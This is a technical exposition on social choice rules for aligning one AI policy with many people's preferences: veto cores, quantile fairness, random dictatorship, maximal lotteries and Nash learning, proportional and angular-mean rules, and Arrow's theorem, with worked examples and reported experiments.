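Quantiles are a poor measure of how much someone likes a policy when a prompt has many possible responses. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 possible responses and one person's rewards for them have a standard deviation of 0.3. Random policies spread their probability over so many responses that their returns have a standard deviation of only about 0.003. A policy whose return is 0.01 above average therefore beats more than 99.9% of all policies, and 0.9-approval requires a return only about 0.004 above average.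 The Borda score is then close to a count of the people who do better than they would under a random policy. It hardly distinguishes someone who does slightly better from someone who gets their favourite answer. Estimating quantiles from random samples also becomes unreliable, because most policies worth choosing beat nearly all the samples.

Removing scales can even take influence away from a minority. If N's members truly cared four times as much as M's, maximising the sum of rewards would lead to b, but Borda would still pick a, because it uses only the order of preferences and ignores how much is at stake for the three people who lose.

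## Which fairness guarantees need no comparison of people's rewards?

Borda count and plurality ignore the scale of people's rewards, but in the ten-person example they still give everything to the seven people in M. Two other rules also use only each person's own ordering of the policies, but they guarantee something to everyone. The proportional veto core lets every group of people rule out policies in proportion to its size, and quantile fairness chooses a policy that is as high as possible in each person's ranking.

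### The proportional veto core

The veto core comes from Moulin (1981), in *The proportional veto principle*, and originally applied to a finite list of candidates. The idea is that x% of the voters should be able to veto x% of the candidates. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues replaced counting with volume, and Alamdari and colleagues carried the definition over to policies. A coalition $T$, meaning any set of people, blocks a policy $\pi$ if there is a set $B$ of policies such that every member of $T$ prefers everything in $B$ to $\pi$, and

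$$\frac{\text{vol}(B)}{\text{vol}(\mathcal{O})}>1-\frac{|T|}{n}.$$

The core is the set of policies that no coalition can block. For example, 60% of the people can block a policy if they agree that more than 40% of all policies are better. All $n$ people together can block any policy that could be improved for everyone. A single person can block any policy below quantile $1/n$ in their own ranking, which is a weak protection. But if a share $\alpha$ of the population has identical preferences, every core policy is at quantile $\alpha$ or better for them. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues prove that this guarantee weakens only gradually when the members' preferences are similar but not identical.

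In the ten-person example, M can insist on quantile 0.7, which requires a return of at least 0.65, and N can insist on quantile 0.3, which requires at least 0.42. Always answering c is outside the core because it is at quantile 0.6 for M. M's members therefore prefer 40% of all policies to it, and a group of seven out of ten needs to prefer only a little over 30% to block it. Always answering a is also outside the core, because N blocks it. The core is the part of the Pareto front where the returns for M and N run from (0.65, 0.52) to (0.72, 0.42). These policies answer c between 87% and 71% of the time and otherwise answer a. The weighted Nash policy with both zero points at 0 lies in this range, but defining the core requires no zero points.

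The result depends on letting the policy mix answers. If it had to give one fixed answer, answer a would be the only one in the core, because three of the ten people are too few to veto one of the three answers.

### Successive cuts

Checking the definition directly would mean checking every coalition, and ten people form 1,023 of them. An algorithm of successive cuts finds a core policy without doing so:

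1. Start with the whole occupancy polytope.
2. Let the first person remove the policies they like least, up to a volume of $r=\frac1n-\frac{\varepsilon}{n+1}$ times the original volume, where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance.
3. Let each of the others do the same in turn with whatever is left.
4. From the remainder, return the policy with the highest sum of returns.

Because returns are linear, each removal adds one linear constraint, $J_i(\pi)\ge v_i$, and the remainder is still a polytope. A binary search finds each $v_i$ using volume estimates.

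Some policies always remain, because each of the $n$ people removes a share $r$ of the volume that is slightly less than $1/n$. Every remaining policy is in the core. To see why, suppose a coalition $T$ prefers every policy in some set $B$ to a remaining policy $\pi$. Each member of $T$ removed their least-liked policies first and never reached $\pi$, so they can't have removed anything in $B$. The slices removed by $T$'s members therefore don't overlap with $B$ or with each other, so $B$ has at most a share $1-|T|r$ of the volume. That is less than $1-|T|/n+\varepsilon$, the share $T$ needs to block $\pi$ when the definition includes the tolerance $\varepsilon$.

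Chooi and colleagues show why a tolerance is necessary in general. If the options are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and everybody prefers higher numbers, then the whole group can block any option by choosing a higher one. But an occupancy polytope includes its boundary, so the core there is non-empty even at $\varepsilon=0$.

The order of the cuts affects the result. In the example, with a tiny $\varepsilon$, the algorithm ends at (0.72, 0.42) if N's members cut first and at (0.65, 0.52) if M's do. Cutting last is an advantage because the earlier cuts have already removed some policies that those who cut later would have used their own share to remove. For finite lists, *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) addresses this with a method in which everyone removes candidates simultaneously at the same speed. The same procedure on the triangle ends at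 about (0.70, 0.45).

Step 4 is the only step that adds up people's rewards. With three answers, the remaining region is tiny, so the sum decides almost nothing. In many dimensions, though, a region with little volume can still be wide. With ten people and $\varepsilon=0.01$, about 0.9% of the volume remains. Shrinking the 1,215-dimensional polytope of the warehouse experiment below by only 0.4% in every direction would leave a copy with that volume. The sum could then decide most of the outcome.

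### Quantile fairness

A policy is $q$-quantile fair if everyone's quantile, $F_i(J_i(\pi))$, is at least $q$. The centroid of the polytope guarantees everyone a quantile of at least $1/e$, or about 0.37, regardless of their reward functions or how many people there are.

For each person, the policies exactly as good as the centroid form a flat cut through it, and the person's quantile is the share of the volume on the worse side. So we need to know how unevenly such a cut can divide the volume.

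The worst case is a cone cut through its centroid, parallel to its base. In $d$ dimensions, the centroid lies $d/(d+1)$ of the way from the tip to the base, so the piece at the tip is a copy of the cone scaled by that factor, with $(d/(d+1))^d$ of the volume. This share is 4/9 for a triangle and 0.386 in ten dimensions, and it falls towards $1/e$ as $d$ grows. Grünbaum's inequality states that no cut through the centroid of a convex body leaves a smaller share on either side. The standard proof reshapes the body into a cone without changing the volume on either side of the cut. Because the body is convex, this can only move the centroid towards the tip, so cutting the cone through its own centroid leaves a tip no larger than the original piece.

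With $\ell$ state-action pairs, the polytope has at most $\ell-1$ dimensions, so the guarantee is $((\ell-1)/\ell)^{\ell-1}$. In the example, c is at 0.6 for everyone, above the guaranteed 4/9.

Alamdari and colleagues state correctly that no larger guarantee is possible, but their example doesn't show it. It has one state, $\ell$ actions and $\ell$ people, each of whom wants a different action. Mixing all the actions equally then puts everyone at a quantile of about 0.63 when $\ell$ is large, well above $1/e$. The example works if each person instead dislikes a different action and is indifferent among the others. Any chosen policy must give some action a probability of at least $1/\ell$. The policies that give this action a probability of at least $1/\ell$ form a copy of the whole polytope scaled by a factor of $1-1/\ell$, with a fraction $((\ell-1)/\ell)^{\ell-1}$ of its volume. The person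 who dislikes the action prefers every policy outside this copy to the chosen one, so their quantile is at most that fraction.

The max-quantile rule finds the highest $q$ that some policy can give everyone. For a given $q$, a linear programme checks whether some policy gives each person the required return $F_i^{-1}(q)$, and a binary search narrows down $q$. In the example, $q=0.5$ requires a return of 0.55 for everyone, which c provides. $q=0.75$ requires 0.68 for everyone, which no policy can provide. The search converges to 0.6, and ten tests locate $q$ to within 0.001. If many policies reach the best $q$, Alamdari and colleagues again choose the one with the highest sum of returns.

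A $q$-quantile fair policy also has a Borda score at least $q$ times the highest possible, since nobody's quantile can exceed 1. Answer c exceeds this guarantee, with a score of 6.0 against 7.0 for a.

The two guarantees conflict in the example because the max-quantile rule picks c, which M's seven members can block. The max-quantile rule ignores group size, as max-min on raw returns does, so it would still pick c with ninety-nine people in M and one in N. The core would then give M about 0.94 or 0.95 and N less than 0.1. Max-quantile also requires assuming that one person's 60th percentile is equivalent to another's. The core needs no such comparison, because it depends only on who prefers what, and it gives everyone the same veto power.

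### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested max-quantile and five other rules, but not the veto core, in a simulated environment. An inspector looks after five warehouses, each of which is normal, risky or in an incident, which makes $3^5=243$ states. At each step the inspector can monitor one warehouse or none. A monitored warehouse returns to normal, and any other warehouse moves one stage closer to an incident with a probability drawn at random between 0.5 and 0.8.

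Each person cares about certain warehouses. An incident in one of them gives that person a penalty between 100 and 250 unless the inspector is monitoring the warehouse at that moment, and monitoring carries a penalty of 1. Each person's incident penalties are multiplied by a personal scale, drawn at random between 0.25 and the number of people. One scenario has five people who each care about a different warehouse, and the other has ten people who each care about a random subset of the warehouses.

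The sum and the egalitarian rule (leximin) used these raw rewards. The results use returns rescaled to run from 0 to 1, averaged over ten random instances. The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same return. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns.

| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
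| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| 0.8-approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| 0.9-approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

Max-quantile had the most equal returns in both scenarios. Its lead over Borda was about the size of the standard error with five people and clear with ten, though with ten its Nash welfare was slightly lower than Borda's. The utilitarian policy had the highest total return but almost ignored one person.

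The personal scales explain much of the gap. With five people, the largest possible scale is 20 times the smallest, so the same incident can lower one person's return by 500 and another's by 25. The utilitarian rule favours the first person, and so does the egalitarian rule, because that person's raw return looks far worse. The evaluation then removes the scales, which had no effect on the other four rules. The experiment confirms that the utilitarian and egalitarian rules depend on scales, but it doesn't show how they would perform if they also used the rescaled returns, which would have been the natural control.

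### What if someone lists an answer twice?

Both guarantees measure support by volume, which depends on how the developer describes the actions. Suppose the ten-person example lists answer a twice, perhaps in two wordings that everybody values equally. Preferences and possible returns stay the same, but the triangle of policies becomes a tetrahedron, with a larger share of its volume in policies that M likes. The quantile of c falls from 0.60 to 0.36 for M and rises from 0.60 to 0.84 for N.

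| | One copy of a | Two copies of a |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max-quantile policy | always c | 27% a, 73% c |
| Its returns (M, N) | (0.60, 0.60) | (0.71, 0.44) |
| One end of the core | (0.65, 0.52) | (0.77, 0.35) |
| Other end of the core | (0.72, 0.42) | (0.81, 0.28) |

Under max-quantile, the duplicate cuts the return of each member of N by more than a quarter. The old and new cores don't overlap, so every policy that was acceptable before is now blocked. A duplicate of b would move the results in N's favor instead. Whoever writes the list of actions can therefore shift the outcome without changing anyone's rewards, so even a scale-free rule depends on an arbitrary input.

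Chooi and colleagues defend this kind of dependence. Some voting rules are clone-proof, meaning that adding copies of an option doesn't change the result. In their example, a model insults a minority in 1% of its summaries. A clone-proof rule treats the interchangeable neutral summaries as one option, so the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it. Under the veto core, the minority can veto the insult because the insult has little weight. Chooi and colleagues also note that clone-proofness protects only against exact copies, while text models mostly produce near-copies.

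The defence works if the options' weights are meaningful, as they are when they come from a model's output frequencies. It doesn't help with a uniform volume over a hand-written list, where option a has twice the weight only because someone listed it twice.

### Choosing a different measure

Ray Chaudhury and colleagues note that their definition of the core works with any finite measure, not only uniform volume. For finite lists of candidates, *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) allows any weights on voters and candidates, and equal weights give Moulin's core.

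So a developer who knows that two answers are copies can split the weight between them. In the example, we can draw random policies from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over proportions, with weights of ½ on each copy of a and 1 on each of b and c. The copies' combined probability then has the same distribution as a's did before, and c is back at 0.6 for everyone. However, it is difficult to decide what counts as a copy.

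*$k$-Approval Veto* (2025) weights each candidate in proportion to the number of people who rank it among their top $k$. With $k=1$, two copies of a would split the first-place votes that a had, so their total weight would stay the same. But c would have no weight, because nobody ranks it first.

For a language model, the measure could again be the reference policy's distribution over single responses. Splitting an answer into several wordings then doesn't matter, because the total probability of the answer stays the same. But the reference policy's probabilities now determine who can veto what. In the example, the majority M blocks c if the reference policy answers a more than 30% of the time, and the minority N blocks a if it does so less than 30% of the time. The core therefore contains only a above 30% and only c below 30%, as long as the reference policy answers b less than 70% of the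 time.

Chooi and colleagues suggest getting a distribution that people can accept from a base model, since models seem to be more politically moderate before the later stages of training, or from a model that writes from the viewpoint of a randomly chosen voter. Another proposal is to scale each person's utilities to add up to 1, then weight each option by its average utility, so that a coalition needs to be larger to veto an option that people value more. But this requires comparing people's rewards again, which the core was supposed to make unnecessary.

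### Neural networks and language models

The existence proof for the core doesn't require linear returns or a convex set of options, so it applies to neural networks. The $1/e$ guarantee requires convexity. For example, if ten people must choose one of ten already trained models and each person ranks a different model last, any choice is someone's worst, at quantile 0.1, which is below $1/e$.

Even where the set of policies is convex, both guarantees are weak for a language model under the uniform volume. The centroid of the model's policy polytope gives every possible string of text the same probability, so a policy at the centroid's quantile is only about as good for a person as random text. In the earlier example with 10,000 possible responses, seven people out of ten who agree completely can insist on a return only about 0.002 above that of an average response.

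Because the space of possible networks is so large, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues sampled from it. They first trained one image classifier jointly for all participants. Each participant then generated variants by moving its parameters in the direction that most improved the model on their own data. The participants successively removed their least favourite variants, and the algorithm returned the survivor with the highest total utility. On CIFAR-10, with 100 participants whose data differed widely, the selected model was at quantile 0.85 or better for every participant, compared with 0.79 for standard joint training. Total utility was about the same. These quantiles are relative to the sampled variants and the baseline models, not to all possible networks.

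The same approach could work for fine-tuned language models, but neither this paper nor *Policy Aggregation* tried it. Chooi and colleagues came closest, with a method for choosing one written statement that a population can accept. It samples statements from a model, then repeatedly asks a random person to strike out their least favourite until one is left. The number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the population. For a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 10,800 statements.

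The experiments used far fewer. GPT-5-mini simulated 100 voters with different personal profiles and wrote 100 statements on each of six political topics. The rules used only 20 voters and 20 statements at a time. The table covers the topic of abortion and gives the average tolerance at which the chosen statement enters the core for all 100 voters and statements, so lower is better.

| Rule | Tolerance needed |
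| --- | --- |
| Simultaneous veto | 0.0008 |
| Borda | 0.0075 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 |

The Schulze method is the voting rule in the Habermas machine, a system that drafts group statements for people who disagree. The veto rule was bound to do well on a measure derived from the veto core, but it did so using only a fifth of the voters and statements, far fewer than the worst-case theory requires. Statements that a GPT model wrote as compromises scored between 0.003 and 0.011 on this topic. When all the simulated voters were conservatives, these statements did much worse, sometimes worse than a random statement, while the veto rule stayed close to 0. Even when the model received descriptions of the conservative voters, its average score was still about ten times the veto rule's.

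## Can one policy reflect groups in proportion to their size?

The proportional veto core lets three people out of ten rule out three tenths of the policies, but it doesn't determine how often they get what they want. Proportional influence on a model's behaviour can mean several things. If 30% of people like answer b best, the model could give answer b 30% of the time. If the model ranks many items, its order could match that group's order on at least 30% of all pairs. Over a long series of decisions, the group could get its way in three out of ten. Rules for such a series often keep a record of who has lost out and favour those people later. A fixed policy keeps no record, so it can guarantee a share over time only on average.

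### Letting one person decide

Random dictatorship picks one person by lottery and does what that person most wants. In the ten-person example, it answers a 70% of the time and b 30% of the time, which gives M a return of 0.70 and N a return of 0.30. It needs no common unit or zero point because it uses only each person's favourite. Nobody can gain by misreporting their favourite.

The lottery's weakness is that it never chooses a compromise. It ignores answer c because c is nobody's favourite. The weighted Nash policy gives M 0.70, the same as the lottery, but gives N more, 0.45. After the draw, nobody can do better without hurting the winner, but before the draw, switching to the weighted Nash policy would help N without hurting M.

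A lottery over people doesn't require a separate model for each person. In an environment small enough to write out, the policy whose occupancy measure is the average of everybody's favourites has the same returns as the lottery. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a similar result for models that choose between two offered responses using a single list of weights. Everyone's welfare is linear in the model's impact vector, so the lottery's expected welfare depends only on the average of the ideal models' impact vectors. If that average lies inside the polytope of impacts, some list of weights produces it, and that single model gives everybody the same expected welfare as the lottery. If it lies on the boundary, for example because everybody agrees about every question, models with larger and larger weights approach it but never reach it. Similarly, the fitted probabilities of the pooled reward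 model described earlier gave everyone the same average return as a randomly chosen labeller, though they didn't match the labeller on each question.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that the lottery can lose almost all of the attainable total welfare. Suppose 99 people prefer response x to response y by 0.01 each, and one person prefers y by 100. The lottery picks x 99% of the time, even though x makes the majority only 0.99 better off in total and the one person 100 worse off. Changing the lottery's weights doesn't help, because any weights fixed in advance are badly wrong for some population.

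This result depends on comparing one person's return of 100 with another's 0.01. If everyone's returns run from 0 to 1, the worst case is much milder. When each of $n$ people has an equal chance of having their best policy chosen, each gets an expected return of at least $1/n$. The total is therefore at least 1, and no policy can achieve a total above $n$.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) report other objections to the lottery itself in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, including that it leaves too much to chance, ignores everyone except the person drawn, and may be unsuitable for major decisions. Chance matters less for a chatbot that answers millions of prompts, since every group gets close to its share. But two users who ask the same question may get contradictory answers, and if one of the ten people wants an abusive answer, about a tenth of users will receive it.

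### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A policy can randomise without being proportional. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats in a majority contest. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to language models. They replace the reward model with a preference model $p(y\succ y'\mid x)$, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The objective is

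$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\ y'\sim\pi'}\big[p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big].$$

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* describes a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to produce the preferred response. Because the game is symmetric, the equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. "Nash" refers to this equilibrium, not to the product of returns. During training, the model writes one response, and a blend of the current and original models writes another. The reward is the preference model's score for the pair.

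Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that this method approximates a maximal lottery. A maximal lottery gives probability 1 to a Condorcet winner, which is an answer that beats every other answer in head-to-head majority votes. In the ten-person example, a beats both b and c by seven votes to three. The policy therefore always answers a and N gets nothing, and the same would happen if the split were 51 to 49.

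In practice, training adds a KL penalty, which makes the equilibrium unique, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that gives each answer a probability of one third, the ten-person equilibrium gives answer a 79% of the time, c 13% and b 8%. The minority keeps some influence only because of the penalty, and that influence disappears as $\beta$ approaches zero.

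Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard majority rule as an advantage. Their main example has the same form as the earlier six-to-four case, in which pooled RLHF picks the compromise c although most people like a best. A maximal lottery picks a, which the other four like least. Anyone who wants a model to follow the majority should prefer the lottery, but its choice is less proportional than the compromise.

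Maximal lotteries mix responses when majorities form a cycle. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people and three responses. Type 1 prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, type 2 prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$, and type 3 prefers $y_3$ to $y_2$. Each type is indifferent about the other pairs. If the types are equally common, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. Pooled RLHF would pick a single response, and a tiny change in the population could change which one.

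Munos and colleagues consider the mixture better aligned with diverse preferences, but its probabilities don't match the sizes of the groups that want each response. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If type 1 makes up 23.3% of people and the other types 38.3% each, the equilibrium assigns 23.3% to $y_3$, which type 3 favours, and 38.3% to $y_2$, which the smaller type 1 favours.

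With more responses, some may get zero probability even though they belong to a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) gives an example of a four-way cycle where the only equilibrium gives three responses a probability of one third each and the fourth zero. The paper also proves that the equilibrium uses only responses from the Condorcet winning set, a top group whose members all beat every response outside it. The model therefore never gives a response outside this set, even if it is some people's favourite.

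### Inferring group sizes from comparisons

A developer who knows everyone's favourite can run random dictatorship directly. But preference datasets often contain only anonymous comparisons, which don't reveal the favourites. The ten people in the first population produce the same comparisons as the second population described earlier, in which three people like c best and nobody likes b best. Random dictatorship would answer b 30% of the time for the first population and c 30% of the time for the second, so no method that uses only the comparisons can reproduce it.

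Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, instead work out how large each group could be. Here a group consists of everyone with the same favourite response. Anyone whose favourite is $y_i$ prefers it to every rival, so the group can't be larger than the share of people who prefer $y_i$ to any particular rival. Its share $w_i$ is therefore at most

$$u_i=\min_{y\ne y_i}\,p(y_i\succ y).$$

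The algorithm gives each response a probability proportional to this limit, $\pi(y_i)=u_i/\sum_j u_j$. This choice is cautious because each group might be as large as its limit, and proportional probabilities maximize the worst-case ratio $\pi(y_i)/w_i$.

In the ten-person example, the limits are 0.7 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.3 for c, which add up to 1.3. The policy therefore answers a 54% of the time and b and c 23% of the time each. The share for c is that high because the data are consistent with 30% of people liking c best. M's return is 0.68 and N's is 0.37. The policy isn't Pareto optimal because it mixes a and b, but every group gets at least $1/1.3=77\%$ of its proportional share in either of the two possible populations.

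Kim, Zhang and colleagues judge rules by four axioms:

- Monotonicity requires that an answer's probability never falls when people move it up their rankings.
- Pareto efficiency requires the policy to favour an answer that everybody prefers to another.
- Population-proportional alignment requires each group's favourite to get at least some positive fraction $\alpha$ of the group's share, where $\alpha$ may depend on the population.
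- Population-bounded manipulability limits how far a group can raise its favourite's probability by misreporting its preferences. With their algorithm, a group with 30% of the population can never push it above 65%.

Their algorithm satisfies all four, while pooled RLHF and Nash learning fail the last two. No rule can satisfy the third and also always choose a Condorcet winner, because always choosing one response gives every other group's favourite a probability of zero. Kim, Zhang and colleagues therefore add a parameter, here written $s$, and make each response's probability proportional to $u_ie^{su_i}$. At $s=0$ this is the original rule. As $s$ grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest limit $u_i$, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

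The guarantee weakens as the number of responses grows. For any two responses, $u_i+u_j\le1$, because no one can prefer each response to the other. With $m$ responses, the limits $u_i$ therefore add up to at most $m/2$, and every group gets at least $2/m$ of its share. Kim, Zhang and colleagues prove that no method based on comparisons alone can guarantee more than this for every population. The guarantee is two thirds of a group's share with three responses and 0.2% of it with a thousand.

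The method was first tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The win rate is how often people prefer the policy's film to one chosen at random.

| Method | Win rate | Lowest ratio of probability to group share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional rule, $s=0$ | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Proportional rule, large $s$ | 77.8% | 0 |

Proportionality lowered the win rate by 18 points here. This is unsurprising, because giving every film's supporters their share means often recommending films that most people don't want.

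Kim, Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. On ten questions about favourite colours, with ten colours and 1,000 simulated people, the proportional rule raised the lowest ratio from 0 under DPO to 0.088, while the win rate against the original model fell from 86% to 62%. The ratio of 0.088 is less than half the floor of $2/10$ that an exact solution would guarantee. On ordinary instructions, the lowest ratio was 0.14 when simulated groups differed in the expertise they wanted, compared with 0.13 for DPO, and 0.50 when they differed in the style they wanted, compared with 0.38 for DPO. Win rates fell by less than a point. They attribute the smaller differences to measurement noise, since GPT-4.1 had to decide which group each answer served.

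The method also uses only each group's favourite, so a compromise gets no credit when a group likes it nearly as much. N therefore gets 0.37, below the 0.45 it would get under the weighted Nash policy.

### Averaging preference vectors

Systems that repeatedly make the same kind of decision often rank options with a fixed formula. As in the earlier model, person $i$ has a list of feature weights $\theta_i$ and prefers the option with the higher weighted sum. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) applied this model to data from the Moral Machine, a website where 1.3 million people had judged dilemmas for self-driving cars. It estimated each person's weights and averaged them to get society's weights.

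Feffer and colleagues show that this average underrepresents minorities. Suppose the majority's weights are $\theta$ and a 30% minority wants the exact opposite, so its weights are $-\theta$. The average is $0.7\theta-0.3\theta=0.4\theta$, which ranks everything exactly as $\theta$ does, so the minority has no effect on the ranking. Taking the median of each weight is even worse, because the median always equals the majority's weight, whatever the minority's weights are.

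For less extreme disagreements, Feffer and colleagues assume that the options' features are spherically symmetric, meaning that the difference between two options is equally likely to point in any direction. Two people whose weights are an angle of $\phi$ radians apart then disagree about a fraction $\phi/\pi$ of all pairs. Only the direction of a person's weights affects their choices, so they scale everyone's weights to the same length, which treats everyone's preferences as equally strong.

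In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) replace the ordinary mean with the angular mean, the direction $\theta$ that minimises $\sum_i\alpha_i\,\angle(\theta,\theta_i)^2$, where $\alpha_i$ is the population share of the people with weights $\theta_i$. With two groups, the angular mean divides the angle between their weight vectors in proportion to the groups' sizes. The table shows how often a 30% minority gets its way on the pairs the two groups disagree about.

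| Angle between the groups | Ordinary mean | Angular mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60° | 28% | 30% |
| 90° | 26% | 30% |
| 150° | 13% | 30% |
| 180° | 0% | 30% |

Baharav and colleagues prove that under spherical symmetry, for any number of types and features, each type agrees with the angular mean's ranking in the long run on a fraction of pairs at least equal to its share of the population. Type $i$ agrees on a fraction $1-\phi/\pi$ of pairs, where $\phi$ is the angle between $\theta_i$ and the angular mean, so it is enough to show that this angle is never more than $(1-\alpha_i)\pi$, where $\alpha_i$ is the type's share.

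The proof supposes that it is further away, at a distance $D$, and finds a better direction. Move a distance $L$ directly away from $\theta_i$, past the point opposite it, so that the path begins to approach $\theta_i$ from the other side. Distances on a sphere grow no faster than they would on a flat surface, and the first-order changes cancel because the starting point is a minimum. The objective therefore changes by at most

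$$L^2+4\pi\alpha_i(\pi-D-L).$$

With $L=2\pi\alpha_i$, this equals $4\pi\alpha_i\big((1-\alpha_i)\pi-D\big)$, which is negative if $D$ is greater than $(1-\alpha_i)\pi$. The original direction then wasn't the minimum after all.

The guarantee can mean little when groups are directly opposed. Suppose M and N disagree only about length, and neither cares about formality. The angular mean is 54° from M's weights, so it puts a weight of 0.59 on length and 0.81 on formality, favoring either more formality or less. N gets its way on 30% of pairs because formality often decides the ranking. These are mostly pairs that differ little in length, where N has least to gain. Compared with a coin flip, N loses 59% of the most it could lose, while under random dictatorship it would lose 40%.

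Rankings that are equally proportional on pairs can also put different options first. In the ten-person example, N's ranking is the reverse of M's. The rankings a, b, c and c, a, b each agree with M on two pairs and with N on one, so they are equally proportional. But c, everybody's second choice, is last in the first ranking and first in the second. A chatbot that gives only its top answer would give a under the first ranking and c under the second.

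Spherical symmetry is also a strong assumption. Percentiles of independent traits, which Baharav and colleagues suggest as a natural example, don't satisfy it because they fill a cube. But in their experiments, the angular mean remained proportional when they drew options from other distributions.

### Proportionality within each batch

A long-run share may not satisfy a group that loses every comparison in a particular batch, such as today's list of patients waiting for a kidney. Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed list of weights can always give every type its share within each batch, even on average over batches. If the options in a batch lie almost on a straight line in the space of features, two opposed groups rank them in opposite orders. Any fixed weights reproduce one of those orders, so the other group gets nothing in that batch. The shortfall shrinks roughly as one over the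 square root of the batch size, because the options in larger batches rarely lie so close to a line.

Patrick Lederer's Proportional Sequential Borda rule avoids the problem by not using fixed weights. It ranks the Borda winner first, reduces each group's influence according to how much it contributed to that win, and repeats the process for the next place. Each group agrees with the result on at least its share of the pairs, rounded down. However, nobody can state in advance how much each feature will count.

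Baharav and colleagues compared these rules on preferences about self-driving cars, kidney allocation and food donations, treating each person as a separate type. On the original data, the choice of rule made little difference because people's weights were similar. To create more conflict, they kept only the two features on which people differed most. For batches of ten options, the table gives the lowest ratio of a person's agreement to their proportional share. A ratio below 1 is a violation.

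| Data | People | Ordinary mean | Angular mean | Borda | Proportional Sequential Borda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food donations | 19 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Kidney allocation | 404 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 11 | 76 |
| Self-driving cars | 137 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 30 |

The angular mean passed on all three datasets, and the ordinary mean failed on two. But a ratio above 1 is a weak requirement when each person is entitled to only $1/404$ of the agreement. The angular mean's ratio of 3.3 on kidney allocation means that the worst-served person agreed with fewer than 1% of its pairwise rankings. Under the theorem, people belong to the same type only if their weights are identical, so a large minority whose members' weights differ slightly has no guarantee as a group.

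## Which social choice properties survive, and can people gain by misreporting?

Every rule so far gives something up, and a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 explains why. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. He asked for three properties:

- **Pareto:** if everybody prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x and y.
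- **No dictator:** no single person's preferences always prevail.

No rule has all three.

Reward functions contain more information than rankings, but Sen proved in 1970 that the extra information doesn't by itself avoid Arrow's theorem. Suppose a rule must ignore the scale and level of each person's rewards, since choices between policies don't reveal them. Under independence, the rule must compare a and c using only each person's rewards for a and c. For someone in M, these are 1 and 0.6. Rescaling and shifting can turn them into 1 and 0.99, or into 100 and 0, so the rule can use only their ranking, and Arrow's theorem still applies. The 0.6 measures strength of preference only in relation to b, and independence excludes b from the comparison.

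One way out is to allow comparisons between people. Sen, Kevin Roberts and others worked out which rules then become possible, under some further conditions such as treating everyone alike:

- If gains are comparable between people but levels are not, the rule must be the sum.
- If levels are comparable but gains are not, whoever holds a fixed position must decide. Max-min and leximin let the worst-off decide. A rule that follows the best-off also qualifies, unless we add a preference for equality.
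- If each person has a meaningful zero but there is no common unit, the rule must be the product of returns.

Another way to avoid the theorem is to drop independence, as the volume-based rules do. Adding the unwanted answer d changed the Borda winner from a to c, although nobody's opinion of a or c had changed. The theorem doesn't apply to random dictatorship or the veto core, because neither ranks policies.

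### What each rule keeps

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a higher return, measured by their true reward function, by reporting a false one. The table assumes that the environment is small and that everybody's full reward function is available.

| Rule | Pareto optimal | Unaffected by one person's scale | Unaffected by a constant added to one person's rewards | Influence of group size | Strategyproof | Computation |
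| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | Yes | No | Yes | Proportional weight | No | One linear programme |
| Max-min | With a tie-break | No | No | None | No | One linear programme |
| Nash, fixed zero points | Yes | Yes | No | Proportional exponent | No | Concave programme |
| α-approval | With a tie-break | Yes | Yes | One approval each | No | NP-hard at high thresholds |
| Borda | Yes | Yes | Yes | One quantile each | No | Hardness unknown |
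| Veto core | At zero tolerance | Yes | Yes | Proportional veto | No | One volume search per person |
| Max-quantile | With a tie-break | Yes | Yes | None | No | Repeated linear programmes |
| Random dictatorship | Only after the draw | Yes | Yes | Proportional chance | Yes | One linear programme per person |

Some of these entries need qualifying because max-min, approval and max-quantile can each leave several policies tied, some of them worse for everybody than others. Choosing the tied policy with the highest sum of returns fixes this, since any policy that improved on it would still meet the thresholds and have a higher sum. For approval and max-quantile, the tie-break must use returns rescaled to run from 0 to 1, or the result will again depend on the scale of each person's rewards.

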